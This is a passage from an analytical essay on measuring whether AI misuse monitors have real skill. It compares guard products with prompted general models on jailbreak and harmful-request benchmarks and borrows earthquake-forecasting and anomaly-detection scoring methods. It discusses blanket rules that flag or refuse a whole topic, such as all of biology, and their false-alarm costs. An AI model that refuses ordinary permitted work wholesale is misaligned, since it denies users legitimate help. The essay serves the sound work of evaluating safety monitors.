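The last and most demanding baseline is an ordinary language model with no special training, given a short instruction to label each message harmful or harmless. If a dedicated monitor does worse, a company needs another reason to use it, such as speed or price.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) ran this comparison in January and February 2025 with the BELLS benchmark. They asked six general models to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, and compared them with five specialised products. The harmful prompts included 330 direct requests (30 in each of 11 categories) and more than 4,000 jailbreaks, which disguise a request through role-play, encoding or other tricks.

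| System | Jailbreaks flagged | Direct requests flagged | Benign prompts flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
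| NeMo (guard) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera (guard) | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (guard) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (guard) | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (guard) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The BELLS score gives half its weight to recall, averaged over the two kinds of harmful prompt, and half to the share of benign prompts let through. This is the formula that gave Rule R an area of 0.94, and under it flagging nothing, flagging everything and flagging at random all score 0.5.

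Every general model scored higher than every guard, but the lowest general model, Mistral Large, beat the highest guard, NeMo, by only 0.005, well within the error margins. NeMo is also a prompted general model, the older GPT-3.5 with a more elaborate prompt. GPT-4's lead may be slightly inflated, because Mariaccia and colleagues used it to label the data before people reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in jailbreaks, which helps to explain why they missed nearly all the direct requests, but a company that used either as a general misuse filter would have been badly protected.

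BELLS is weaker evidence that the general models can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones within a dangerous category. All six models flagged all 30 direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a rule that flagged those topics would have done the same. Most of the benign prompts came from ordinary chat, and the published examples include what to do about a snake bite and whether the model likes going to the movies. The score also leaves out harmless questions wrapped in jailbreak templates, so flagging every familiar template doesn't lower a guard's score. Mariaccia and colleagues tested these questions separately and found that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard distinguished poorly between them and harmful ones.

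Dedicated guards look better in a later comparison. In 2026, Hu ran four of them and six open general models on the same items. The general models flagged 32.9% of benign items on average, and all four guards flagged fewer. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

The two results are compatible because Hu's six general models, which had at most 32 billion parameters, were much smaller than the ones in BELLS. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu tested as a reference on a slightly wider set of items, flagged 9.7% of benign items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. That gives it a Peirce score of about 0.71, against 0.075 for Llama-3.1-8B with the same prompt. A developer could make almost any monitor look good by comparing it with a weak enough general model.

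The prompt also affects the results. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in 4 of 12 tests, all with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. A developer who uses this baseline should publish the exact prompt and choose a strong current model, because the GPT-4 of early 2025 would be easy to beat by the end of 2026.

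## Counting how much the alarm covered

Seismologists faced a version of Rule R long before anyone monitored a language model. Most large earthquakes happen in a fairly narrow band around the Pacific, so a permanent alarm over that band would catch most of them. Luen and Stark point out in *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) that an alarm over the whole study area for the whole period would catch every earthquake but provide no useful information. Researchers who test predictions therefore count how much the alarms covered as well as how many earthquakes they caught.

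### The Molchan diagram

The usual tool is the Molchan diagram, named after the seismologist G. Molchan. It plots the miss rate, the share of earthquakes that struck outside any alarm, on the vertical axis and coverage, the share of space and time under alarm, on the horizontal axis. A forecaster who never raises an alarm misses every earthquake and is at the top left corner. One who keeps the whole map under alarm is at the bottom right. Random alarms fall on average on the diagonal between these corners, because random alarms covering 30% of space and time should miss about 70% of the earthquakes. A forecaster below the diagonal has done better than random, and the ideal is the bottom left corner, with no misses and almost no coverage.

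Some earthquake prediction methods give every place a score instead of a yes or no. Such a method can be drawn as a path on a plot of miss rate against coverage. The path starts with nothing under alarm, and as the threshold is lowered, places come under alarm in order of their scores, highest first. Coverage grows, and the miss rate drops a step whenever the alarm reaches a place where an earthquake occurred. *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) summarizes the path by the area above it, called the area skill score. A perfect method gets 1, the worst possible method gets 0, and assigning scores to places at random gives 1/2 on average.

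When harm is rare, the share of traffic under alarm nearly equals the false positive rate, so a Molchan diagram weighted by traffic is practically an upside-down ROC curve. Rule R gets an area skill score of 0.94 on it, the same as on the ROC curve, so the diagram has not solved anything yet.

### Plain coverage and expected harm

The solution is to measure coverage differently. Instead of counting every square mile or every conversation equally, the tester weights each region by its share of the harm expected there before the test begins:

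coverage = sum over all regions of (region's share of expected harm × share of the region under alarm)

Rule R flags all of biology and nothing else. Biology has 90% of the expected misuse, so the rule's coverage is 90% × 100% + 10% × 0% = 90%. Its miss rate is 10%, which puts it exactly on the diagonal.

Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, proved that only this weighting puts every unskilled strategy on the diagonal. Suppose a forecaster knows how active each region is but nothing about when earthquakes will strike. If the forecaster keeps a region under alarm a third of the time, the alarms will catch about a third of its earthquakes. Adding up the regions makes recall equal the weighted coverage, however the forecaster divides the alarms among them.

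With any other weights, the unskilled strategies spread out around the diagonal, sometimes almost as far as the ideal corner. Molchan's example is the relative intensity rule, which puts an alarm wherever earthquakes have been most frequent. If nearly all earthquakes strike a small part of the map, the rule looks nearly perfect when the alarm is measured by plain area, but it has no skill at any threshold when the area is weighted by expected earthquakes.

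Monitor M's 4,000 flags, if placed at random in biology, would cover 2% of the region and so 1.8% of the expected misuse.

| | Rule R | Monitor M |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 28% |
| Coverage by traffic | 2% | 0.04% |
| Coverage by expected misuse | 90% | 1.8% |
| Area skill score by traffic | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Area skill score by expected misuse | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Recall minus coverage by expected misuse | 0 | 0.70 |

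The last row is a Peirce score that uses weighted coverage instead of the false positive rate. It estimates the share of incidents that a monitor caught beyond what luck and knowledge of the region would explain.

Plain coverage, the share of traffic under alarm, still matters for deciding whether Rule R is a sensible policy, because it shows how many users a monitor affects. Molchan similarly recommends weighting by population when the concern is the social and economic side of prediction.

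Both measures are in use. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025), a review, describes a plain version of the diagram and one weighted by past earthquakes. *Integrating b-Value and Background Seismicity Rate for Spatial Earthquake Forecasting* (2026), a study of northern Iran, counts the share of grid cells under alarm. One of its two predictors is the background rate of earthquakes in each cell, which can look skilful when coverage is measured by plain area, even if it adds nothing to a map of past earthquakes.

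The choice of weights can also reverse a comparison between serious methods. Zechar and Jordan tested forecasts for California from a ten-year experiment, using relative intensity as the reference. Neither pattern informatics, a pattern-recognition method, nor the US government's national hazard map did significantly better. *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* shows that with the hazard map as the reference, both relative intensity and pattern informatics do significantly better on the same data over half the range of miss rates. A developer should therefore take the weights from the best simple forecast.

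### Testing nine catches out of ten

A few catches may be luck even when a monitor lies well below the diagonal. The standard check is a binomial test. Let *c* be the coverage, *N* the number of incidents and *h* the number caught. If the flags had no connection with harm beyond the region, each incident would fall under a flag with probability *c*. A particular set of *k* incidents would be flagged, and the rest missed, with probability *c*^*k* × (1 − *c*)^(*N* − *k*). Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose *k* incidents from *N*, then summing from *k* = *h* to *k* = *N*, gives the probability of catching at least *h* incidents by chance.

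Suppose ten incidents come to light and nine of them fell under Rule R's flags. Nine can be chosen from ten in ten ways, so:

probability of nine or more = 10 × *c*^9 × (1 − *c*) + *c*^10

If coverage is taken as 2% of traffic, this probability is about 5 in 10^15, which makes Rule R's result look almost impossible to get by chance. If coverage is instead taken as 90% of expected misuse, the probability is 0.39 + 0.35 = 0.74, so someone who knew only that biology is risky would do as well about three times in four.

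Monitor M would typically catch seven of the ten incidents. With coverage of 1.8%, the probability of catching seven or more by chance is about 7 in 10^11. But a monitor with so little coverage passes this test very easily. It would catch two or more of the ten by chance only 1.3% of the time, so its result could be statistically significant even if it missed eight. A monitor with 90% coverage would have to catch 29 incidents in a row before the probability of doing so by chance fell below 5%.

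Monitor M's result also depends on how finely the company has divided its traffic. Suppose Monitor M's 4,000 flags were simply all the conversations about virology, where the company already expected 72% of all misuse. Monitor M would then be another Rule R on a smaller region. Its coverage would be 72%, and it would make seven or more catches by chance 70% of the time. The weights have to reflect everything the company knew in advance, including which parts of biology are most dangerous.

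### M8 and the trouble with small numbers

The M8 algorithm has had one of the longest tests of this kind. It checks for changes in the pattern of smaller earthquakes, such as rising activity, and declares alarms for earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above in circles more than 1,300 km across. The real-time test began in the early 1990s. By July 2002, M8 had predicted seven of eight such earthquakes, according to *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity*.

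The longer record is less impressive. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, found that M8 predicted 10 of 18 earthquakes from 1992 to 2009. The alarms covered 32.5% of the expected earthquakes, so about six would have fallen within them by chance. The probability of ten or more doing so by chance was 3.7%. On their list, which differs slightly from the earlier count, M8 predicted six of the first nine earthquakes and four of the last nine.

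The result is also fragile. Nobody had set an upper magnitude limit for the target earthquakes in advance, and Molchan and Romashkova chose 8.5 as the most logical. With a limit of 8.7, M8 caught 11 of 21, and the probability rose to 4.7%. Allowing for uncertainty in the weights raised the original 3.7% to 6.4%. One more earthquake would have changed that 6.4% to 3.8% if M8 had caught it, or 9.4% if it had not.

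Molchan and Romashkova conclude that M8 has some skill, and conservatively estimate that it predicted about 20% of the earthquakes through skill rather than chance. They also admit that users for alarms 1,300 km across are hard to find. M8 is therefore close to the opposite of Rule R, which has no skill but might be a sensible policy.

Luen and Stark think that tests like this one are too easy to pass, even with weighted coverage. To show this, they invented a deliberately naive rule that follows every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more with a prediction of another at least as large within 50 km and 21 days. They applied it to a worldwide catalogue for 2000–2004, and it correctly predicted 85 of the 2,013 earthquakes of that size. They then held the alarms fixed and shuffled the times of the earthquakes 1,000 times, and no shuffle gave more than 48 correct predictions. The rule passed easily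 because earthquakes come in clusters, and shuffling their times breaks up the clusters.

Misuse may cluster too, since one person may make dozens of attempts in a week. A rule that flagged everything from an account after its first confirmed offence could pass the binomial test without using any information about the content of later requests. Incidents from the same campaign are also not independent trials. Luen and Stark propose leaving the events as they happened and comparing the predictions with a simple rule that exploits the clustering. For a monitor, that would mean adding the account rule to the baselines and counting each campaign once.

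### RTP and the gambling score

Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP), another earthquake prediction method, made international news in 2003 when its developers claimed two successes, in Japan and California. Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, evaluated all 29 of its alarms up to 2009, most of which lasted about nine months. They used Zhuang's gambling score, which penalizes coverage separately for each alarm.

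The forecaster bets one point on each alarm. The past rate of earthquakes in the area serves as a reference model, which gives the probability *p* that an earthquake would fulfil the alarm anyway. The forecaster loses the point if the alarm fails and wins (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* points if it succeeds. Someone who knows only the past rates should break even, because the expected gain is *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* − (1 − *p*) = 0. A success where *p* is 16% earns about 5 points, and one where *p* is 2.3% earns 43.

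In the running example, the odds determine whether Rule R or Monitor M scores higher. If the odds come from the base rate in biology, each of Rule R's 45 catches is worth about 4,443 points, for a total of 199,955, which exactly cancels its 199,955 false alarms. Monitor M then scores 156,000 points more than Rule R. If the odds come from the base rate over all traffic, Rule R scores 8.8 million points and Monitor M scores 7.2 million.

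RTP's result depended on four disputed alarms, which Zechar and Zhuang scored in two ways:

| Alarm | Problem | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Japan | No magnitude range or duration given in advance | +2.43 | Left out |
| 2, California | No time window or target earthquake defined | +43.07 | Left out |
| 5, Italy | Unclear which magnitude scale applied | +4.69 | −1 |
| 10, Japan | Declared after the earthquake, because data arrived late | +37.38 | Left out |
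| All 29 alarms | | +84.42 | −4.15 |

Fewer than 0.01% of simulated gamblers, who bet for or against each alarm according to the reference odds, did better than RTP on the loose reading, but nearly 94% did on the strict reading. In their summary, Zechar and Zhuang emphasise the first two alarms, which made RTP famous, because its developers had not rigorously specified them beforehand. Those two account for more than half of RTP's total on the loose reading. By the figures in the table, RTP would still have about 39 points without them. Its score becomes negative only when the problems with Alarms 5 and 10 also count against it.

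RTP lost no points for the seven earthquakes that struck its study regions outside any alarm, because Zechar and Zhuang treated the absence of an alarm as no prediction. For the same reason, they could not use the Molchan diagram. Treating silence this way would be wrong for a misuse monitor, because a request that it does not flag goes through. A monitor's gambling score must be reported with its miss rate, or a developer could get a good score by flagging one obvious case a year.

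Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis*, object that the gambling score changes too easily. When they applied Zechar and Zhuang's version to M8 and lowered the prior probability of one successful alarm from 15% to 5%, the probability of getting M8's result by chance fell from 4.75% to 0.95%. Splitting alarms into smaller pieces can have a similar effect. The binomial test is more stable because it uses only relative rates, so an error that doubles the expected harm in every region does not change the coverage. Molchan and Romashkova also considered RTP's record too short for any statistical conclusion, which seems right when one success can be worth 43 points.

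### Hot spots and police patrols

Police analysts use a simpler measure, the predictive accuracy index:

index = share of crime captured ÷ share of area under alarm

Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, compared several ways of mapping past crime in two London districts by how well the maps predicted later crime. On their index, a random map should score about 1. Rule R scores 45 by traffic and 1 by expected misuse, and Monitor M scores 1,800 and 40, the same factors as before. A ratio also favours very small alarms, since a monitor that flagged a single conversation and happened to be right would score 200,000 by traffic while missing the other 49 cases of misuse. Wheeler (2019), in *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves*, makes a related point about homicides. His predictions were better than random, but police would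 have had to patrol a great many places to reach a substantial share of the homicides.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, checked crime predictions that the company Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Each prediction named a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 500 feet on a side. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018. It leaves out boxes that officers had visited, because a patrol might have deterred the crime. Only 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the predicted types matched a prediction. The headline figure in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) is that fewer than half a percent of the predictions were right.

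That percentage is a precision, which would be low for almost any forecast of a crime in one small box during one shift. The Markup judged the software "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" but did not calculate how much the boxes covered. The rough estimates here assume that Plainfield covers about six square miles and ignore overlaps between boxes. With the generous 600-foot boxes that The Markup used for matching, the robbery and assault predictions covered about 2% of the city's space and time and caught 20 of 139 crimes, or 14%, for an index of about 7. The burglary predictions covered about 3.4% and caught 8 of 116, for an index of about 2.

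So Geolitica probably did better than random guessing, but that is a weak baseline. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the blocks. A fixed list of those blocks would get an index of about 11, although the researchers identified them with hindsight. The police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions to the software's from their own experience. Geolitica would have had to beat a map of past crime to show skill, and The Markup's counts do not include that comparison.

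### When the expected harm is uncertain

One objection to weighting by expected harm is that nobody knows exactly how much misuse to expect in each region. Some seismologists have used plain area instead for this reason. Molchan calls this justification "illusory", because without the rates nobody can tell how well an unskilled strategy would do on the plain diagram either. Weighting by traffic amounts to assuming that a conversation about biology is no more likely to be misuse than one about a recipe, which the company knows is false.

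A better response is to carry the uncertainty through the test. For M8, Molchan and Romashkova replaced the estimated coverage with an upper limit:

upper coverage = estimated coverage + √(*Q* ÷ *n*) × *σ*

Here *n* is the number of past earthquakes used to set the weights, and *σ* measures how unevenly the alarms were spread over the regions. *Q* comes from a standard statistical table and grows with the number of regions and the confidence required. For M8, *Q* was 93.2, *n* was 8,508 and *σ* was 0.28, which raised the coverage from 32.5% to 35.4%. If the weights had been based on only 238 past earthquakes, as an earlier critic had proposed, an unskilled strategy could have appeared to predict more than 30% of earthquakes by skill.

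A company with few regions can use a simpler check and report how wrong its weights would have to be to change the verdict. If the 90% for biology came from 50 past incidents, the true share could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. At 79%, Rule R would still get nine or more catches out of ten by chance 35% of the time. Its result would be significant at the 5% level only if biology's true share were below about 61%. Monitor M's result is much less sensitive to the weights. Even if all misuse were in biology, the monitor's coverage would be only 2%, provided that misuse is spread evenly within the region.

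Serious incidents may be too rare to calculate weights from. M8's evaluators had the same problem with great earthquakes and used smaller ones, which are far more common. Smaller earthquakes are an imperfect guide because the ratio of small to large earthquakes differs between regions. In three of the 19 zones that Molchan and Romashkova examined, small earthquakes were unusually common relative to large ones, and allowing for this lowered M8's estimated coverage for 1985–2009 from 41% to 35%. A company could use minor policy violations in the same way, but it would have to check whether minor violations are as good a guide to serious misuse in cybersecurity as they are in biology.

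Taking the weights from the monitor's own past catches would cause a more serious problem. Rule R covers only biology, so its records would put biology's share of misuse at 100% and every other region's at zero. If the company then extended the rule to all of cybersecurity, the new flags would add nothing to its measured coverage, and any catch there would be credited entirely to skill. Police data can have a similar bias, since more patrols in an area may lead to more reported crime there.

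One precaution is to fix the weights using data from before the monitor started. Molchan and Romashkova tried this with earthquakes recorded before M8's test period, and the coverage usually changed by less than one percentage point. But M8 did not affect which earthquakes the instruments recorded, whereas a misuse monitor largely determines which misuse a company finds. If the earlier records came from an older monitor that missed the same kinds of misuse, using them will not help. The company then needs evidence that does not depend on flags, such as reports from outsiders or a random sample of unflagged conversations.

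No region should get a weight of zero just because nobody has found anything there. Zechar and Zhuang faced this problem when an RTP alarm covered an area with no past earthquakes of the target size. They took the rate of earthquakes one magnitude smaller and divided it by ten. In one area even that rate was zero, so they assumed half an earthquake over the whole period of the catalogue. A company could make the same kind of assumption for cybersecurity, and Rule R's new flags would then add to the amount its alarm covered.

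## Anomaly detectors and scoring rules that reward wide alarms

Earthquake researchers penalize a forecaster for all the time an alarm covers. For several years, the usual way of testing anomaly detectors instead gave a detector credit for time it had never flagged.

An anomaly detector reads a stream of measurements, such as the pressure in a water pipe or the load on a server, and flags each time step whose anomaly score is above a threshold. Many anomalies last for hundreds of steps, so it is hard to decide what counts as detecting one. If the tester scores every step separately, a detector that flags only the first 10 steps of a 300-step pump failure has a recall of 3%, even though the operator knew about the failure almost at once.

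In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced a more generous rule, point adjustment. If a detector flags any step of an anomalous segment, the tester counts every step of that segment as flagged. Flags on normal steps stay as they are. The tester then calculates precision, recall and F1 in the usual way. In a worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), this raises the same detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

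### Why long anomalies inflate the score

Suppose a detector flags each step at random with probability *p*. It misses a segment of *L* steps only if it leaves all of them unflagged, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*L*. So:

adjusted recall = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* = 1% and *L* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%.

Precision rises as well, because the adjustment multiplies the correct flags and leaves the false ones alone. If *a* is the share of steps that are anomalous:

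adjusted precision = *a* × adjusted recall ÷ (*a* × adjusted recall + (1 − *a*) × *p*)

With *a* = 5%, precision is 83% and F1 is 0.89. Without the adjustment, the same random flags have a recall of 1%, a precision of 5% and an F1 of 0.02. The inflation depends heavily on the length of the anomalies:

| Length of each anomaly | Adjusted recall | Adjusted precision | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
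| 1 step | 1% | 5% | 0.02 |
| 10 steps | 10% | 33% | 0.15 |
| 90 steps | 60% | 76% | 0.67 |
| 300 steps | 95% | 83% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 steps | almost 100% | 84% | 0.91 |

A timer that flagged every 300th step would do even better than random flags. It would hit each 300-step anomaly exactly once, with a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.97.

Both tricks work because point adjustment merges anomalous steps into segments but leaves normal steps separate. If the tester also cut normal time into 300-step blocks and counted a block as flagged if any step in it was flagged, the random detector would flag 95% of the normal blocks too, and its Peirce score would be 0. A company could make the same mistake by counting caught abusers by account but false alarms by message. A monitor that flagged 1% of messages at random would flag 95% of the users who sent 300 messages, whether they were abusive or harmless.

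### Random scores against published detectors

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) compared random scores with seven published detectors on five popular datasets. For every method, they used the threshold that gave the best result. Of the datasets, SWaT and WADI come from small-scale water systems, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from servers.

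| Dataset | Random, adjusted F1 | Best published, adjusted F1 | Random, plain F1 | Best published, plain F1 | Untrained baseline, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 | 0.789 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 | 0.353 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 | 0.239 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 | 0.229 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 | 0.494 |

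Under point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the datasets. On SMD, where anomalies average only about 90 steps, three detectors beat the random scores.

The plain scores are more worrying for MSL. A random detector gets its best plain F1 by flagging every step, which gives 2*a* ÷ (1 + *a*), where *a* is the share of steps that are anomalous. In MSL that share is 10.5%, so an alarm that never switched off would score 0.190. The best of the seven published detectors scored 0.217. These detectors were hardly better than a permanent alarm, but adjusted scores of around 0.9 had made that hard to see.

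The table's last column gives the better of two baselines that involve no learning. One uses the size of the sensor readings as the anomaly score, and the other uses the errors of a neural network with random weights. GDN, a detector that learns how sensors relate to one another, beat both baselines on four of the five datasets. Most of the other detectors' scores were no better than the baselines'.

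### One line of code

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, had already questioned the datasets themselves. They called a series trivial if one line of code, using only basic functions such as averages and differences, could separate its anomalies from the rest. In the most cited collection, from Yahoo, 316 of the 367 series (86.1%) were trivial. Their code flags a value when its jump from the previous one is unusually large compared with nearby jumps. For 193 of the series, a fixed limit on jump size was enough.

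Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings separately for each series, so nobody could deploy their line of code as a detector. They also accepted that a complex detector tested on easy data may still be useful, but a high score on such data is poor evidence that it is.

Some of the datasets also have what Wu and Keogh call a "run-to-failure bias", meaning that many anomalies come near the end of a recording. A rule that always flagged the end would do well on such data for the same reason that Rule R does well on biology. In a few NASA series, more than half of the test data is one long anomaly, so flagging everything gives a plain F1 of at least 0.67.

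Wu and Keogh's solution was an archive of 250 series with one anomaly each. A detector must name the single most likely location, so it gains nothing from a wide alarm. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos object that real recordings usually contain several anomalies and that the archive leaves some suspicious stretches unlabelled. The test also doesn't measure how often a detector would raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, which Wu and Keogh say testers should evaluate separately.

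### What the repairs still reward

The most direct fix is to count each anomaly once, however long it lasts. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) gives an example in which a detector catches one long anomaly, raises two false alarms and still has an adjusted precision of 0.8. If each alarm counts as one event, only one of the three is right. But if any unbroken run of flags counts as one event, an alarm that never switches off gets a perfect score, because it is a single event that overlaps every anomaly. The composite F-score, which *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends when one warning per anomaly is enough, avoids this by measuring recall over anomalous segments and precision over individual time steps.

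Another fix limits the delay by giving a detector credit only if it flags one of the first *k* steps of an anomaly. With *k* = 10, the random detector's recall falls from 95% to about 10%. But a hit still gets credit for the whole segment, and *Navigating the Metric Maze* warns that precision can remain unreasonably high.

Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting a segment only if the detector had flagged more than *K*% of it. With *K* = 20, a random detector has to flag roughly a fifth of all steps to catch long anomalies, so its precision falls sharply. In their tests on SWaT, F1 averaged over all values of *K* was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores. This rule favours detectors whose alarms stay on, and a detector that gave one prompt alert at the start of a long failure would get almost no credit.

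Range-based measures give credit for an anomaly based on whether the detector flagged any of it, how much it flagged, which part, and in how many pieces. The tester chooses how to weight these criteria. If all the weight goes on the first, any flag inside the anomaly earns full recall again.

Affiliation measures credit each flag by how close in time it is to the nearest anomaly, and they are very forgiving. In Liu and Paparrizos's artificial examples, random scores got an affiliation F1 of about 0.7, and a prediction that came too early and missed the anomaly entirely got 0.95.

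*Volume Under the Surface* (Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure of the same name, or VUS. It adds a buffer on both sides of each anomaly, gives partial credit for flags there, and averages the results over many thresholds and buffer widths. VUS-ROC uses the ROC curve, and VUS-PR uses the precision-recall curve. The buffer is fair to a detector that is a few steps early or late, but it also enlarges the area where any flag earns credit. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average VUS-PR of random scores rose from 0.03 with no buffer to 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 steps.

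For each anomaly, their alternative, AutoVUS, uses the buffer that gives the detector the largest gain over random scores, and it brings the 0.16 back down to 0.04. The difference can be large for real detectors too. In one example, VUS-PR gave 0.689 to a detector that reacted only near the labelled anomalies and 0.608 to one that fluctuated throughout the series and raised a false alarm. AutoVUS gave them 0.605 and 0.261.

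Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested these repairs with detectors that had no skill, such as random noise and regular spikes. The table shows how often one of these detectors scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors on Wu and Keogh's 250 series.

| Scoring rule | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
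| Adjustment with *K* = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Lyu concludes that the repairs work for a single honest run, which is true for testing whether noise can pass for the best detector. A mediocre detector is harder to judge by affiliation F1, because one random attempt typically scores 0.68. The other columns matter to any developer who tries many versions of a monitor and publishes the best. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates VUS-PR less, because the precision of random flags stays close to the base rate. Even so, on NAB, another of Lyu's benchmarks, the best of 41 attempts succeeded on a quarter of the series.

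### How simple detectors do now

Liu and Paparrizos's benchmark, TSB-AD, covers 1,070 series from 40 datasets. They tuned 40 detectors on a separate part of the data and ranked them by VUS-PR. On series with one measurement per step, a version of principal component analysis, an old statistical method that summarises data by a few main patterns, ranked first, and more than half of the top twelve were statistical methods. On series with several measurements per step, neural networks did better, and the top three were a convolutional network, another neural network called OmniAnomaly, and principal component analysis. Large pretrained models detected single-step anomalies well but had trouble with long ones.

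Work from 2026 mostly supports simple methods as baselines but doesn't show that they always perform best. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) argues for linear models that need no gradual training, but recommends that researchers focus on anomalies that probably need more complex methods. In *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), the best methods on TSB-AD included a plain autoencoder (a small network that compresses and rebuilds data) and the linear model DLinear. Both typically took about a second per series. The paper also reports that deep learning can do better on Wu and Keogh's archive than earlier results suggested.

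In *Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors* (2026), a newer learned detector beat nine earlier ones on seven of nine comparisons, but the paper used only three series, from spacecraft and servers. On the Mars rover series, seven of the nine earlier detectors had an area under the ROC curve below 0.55, at best little better than random. Beating them is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the new detector also beats a simple method.

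Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports adjusted F1 alongside plain F1 and Kim and colleagues' stricter version. *ASTER* (2026) warns that detectors that score highest under point adjustment often do worse on plain F1.

### When one alert per incident is enough

The argument for point adjustment is that an operator needs only one alert. A single fault can disturb hundreds of consecutive readings, and once the operator looks, the rest of the fault is easy to find. The argument is good when applied to recall, because a security team that has found an intruder doesn't need a separate alert for each command the intruder types.

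It holds only if the alert comes early enough to be useful. Wu and Keogh describe a pump that weakens over ten days and spoils one batch a day. Detecting the fault on the first day saves ten batches and detecting it on the last day saves one, but point adjustment could give both detectors the same score. Similarly, if a misuse monitor flags only the last of 300 messages, the user may already have everything they wanted.

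The argument also doesn't cover false alarms, which need a separate penalty. The website for *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) lists a SWaT series of 419,919 steps with 27 anomalies, which last 1,876 steps on average. SWaT has about one reading a second, so the series covers nearly five days. If all the anomalies had the average length, a detector that flagged one step in 500 at random would catch about 26 of them, with an adjusted F1 of 0.98. It would also raise about 150 false alarms a day, compared with five or six real incidents.

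A much better detector might catch 24 of the 27 anomalies with two false alarms a day. Its adjusted F1 would be only 0.94, so it would rank below random flags under point adjustment. Reporting the share of incidents caught alongside the number of false alarms per day would show that the detector is better than random flags.

Even the number of false alarms per day can mislead if an alarm can stay on indefinitely, because a permanent alarm might count as one false alarm or none. The tester should therefore also report how much normal time the alarms covered. For Rule R, that means counting all 199,955 harmless biology conversations, even if the company's dashboard shows them as one continuous alert.

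## Testing whether a monitor discriminates inside a category

A service seldom learns which of its biology conversations were misuse, so live traffic rarely shows whether its monitor can tell them from harmless ones. A tester can write the cases instead. In a matched-pair test, the two requests in a pair have the same topic and call for the same kind of help, but only one of them is hazardous. The monitor's selectivity is the difference between its two flag rates:

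selectivity = share of hazardous requests flagged − share of harmless requests flagged

Selectivity is the Peirce score inside a region. Rule R again gets zero, because it flags both requests in every biology pair. If Monitor M flagged 80 of 100 hazardous requests and 30 of their 100 harmless twins, its selectivity would be 50 percentage points. M flags only 2% of harmless biology conversations in the running example, but most of those are easy cases such as homework, while a tester makes the twins hard on purpose.

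### Why harmful prompts alone are not enough

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of protein-design tasks. Each set has three versions of the same task, with target proteins of low, intermediate and high risk. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The benign version names a human protein, and the riskiest names a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of controlled agents. The tests covered whole products, so a refusal could come from the model itself or from filters around it.

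Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly seek help with making something more harmful. Seven models refused all 15 in every one of five trials. A rule that refused all of biology would have done equally well. The matched sets reveal large differences between five of those models:

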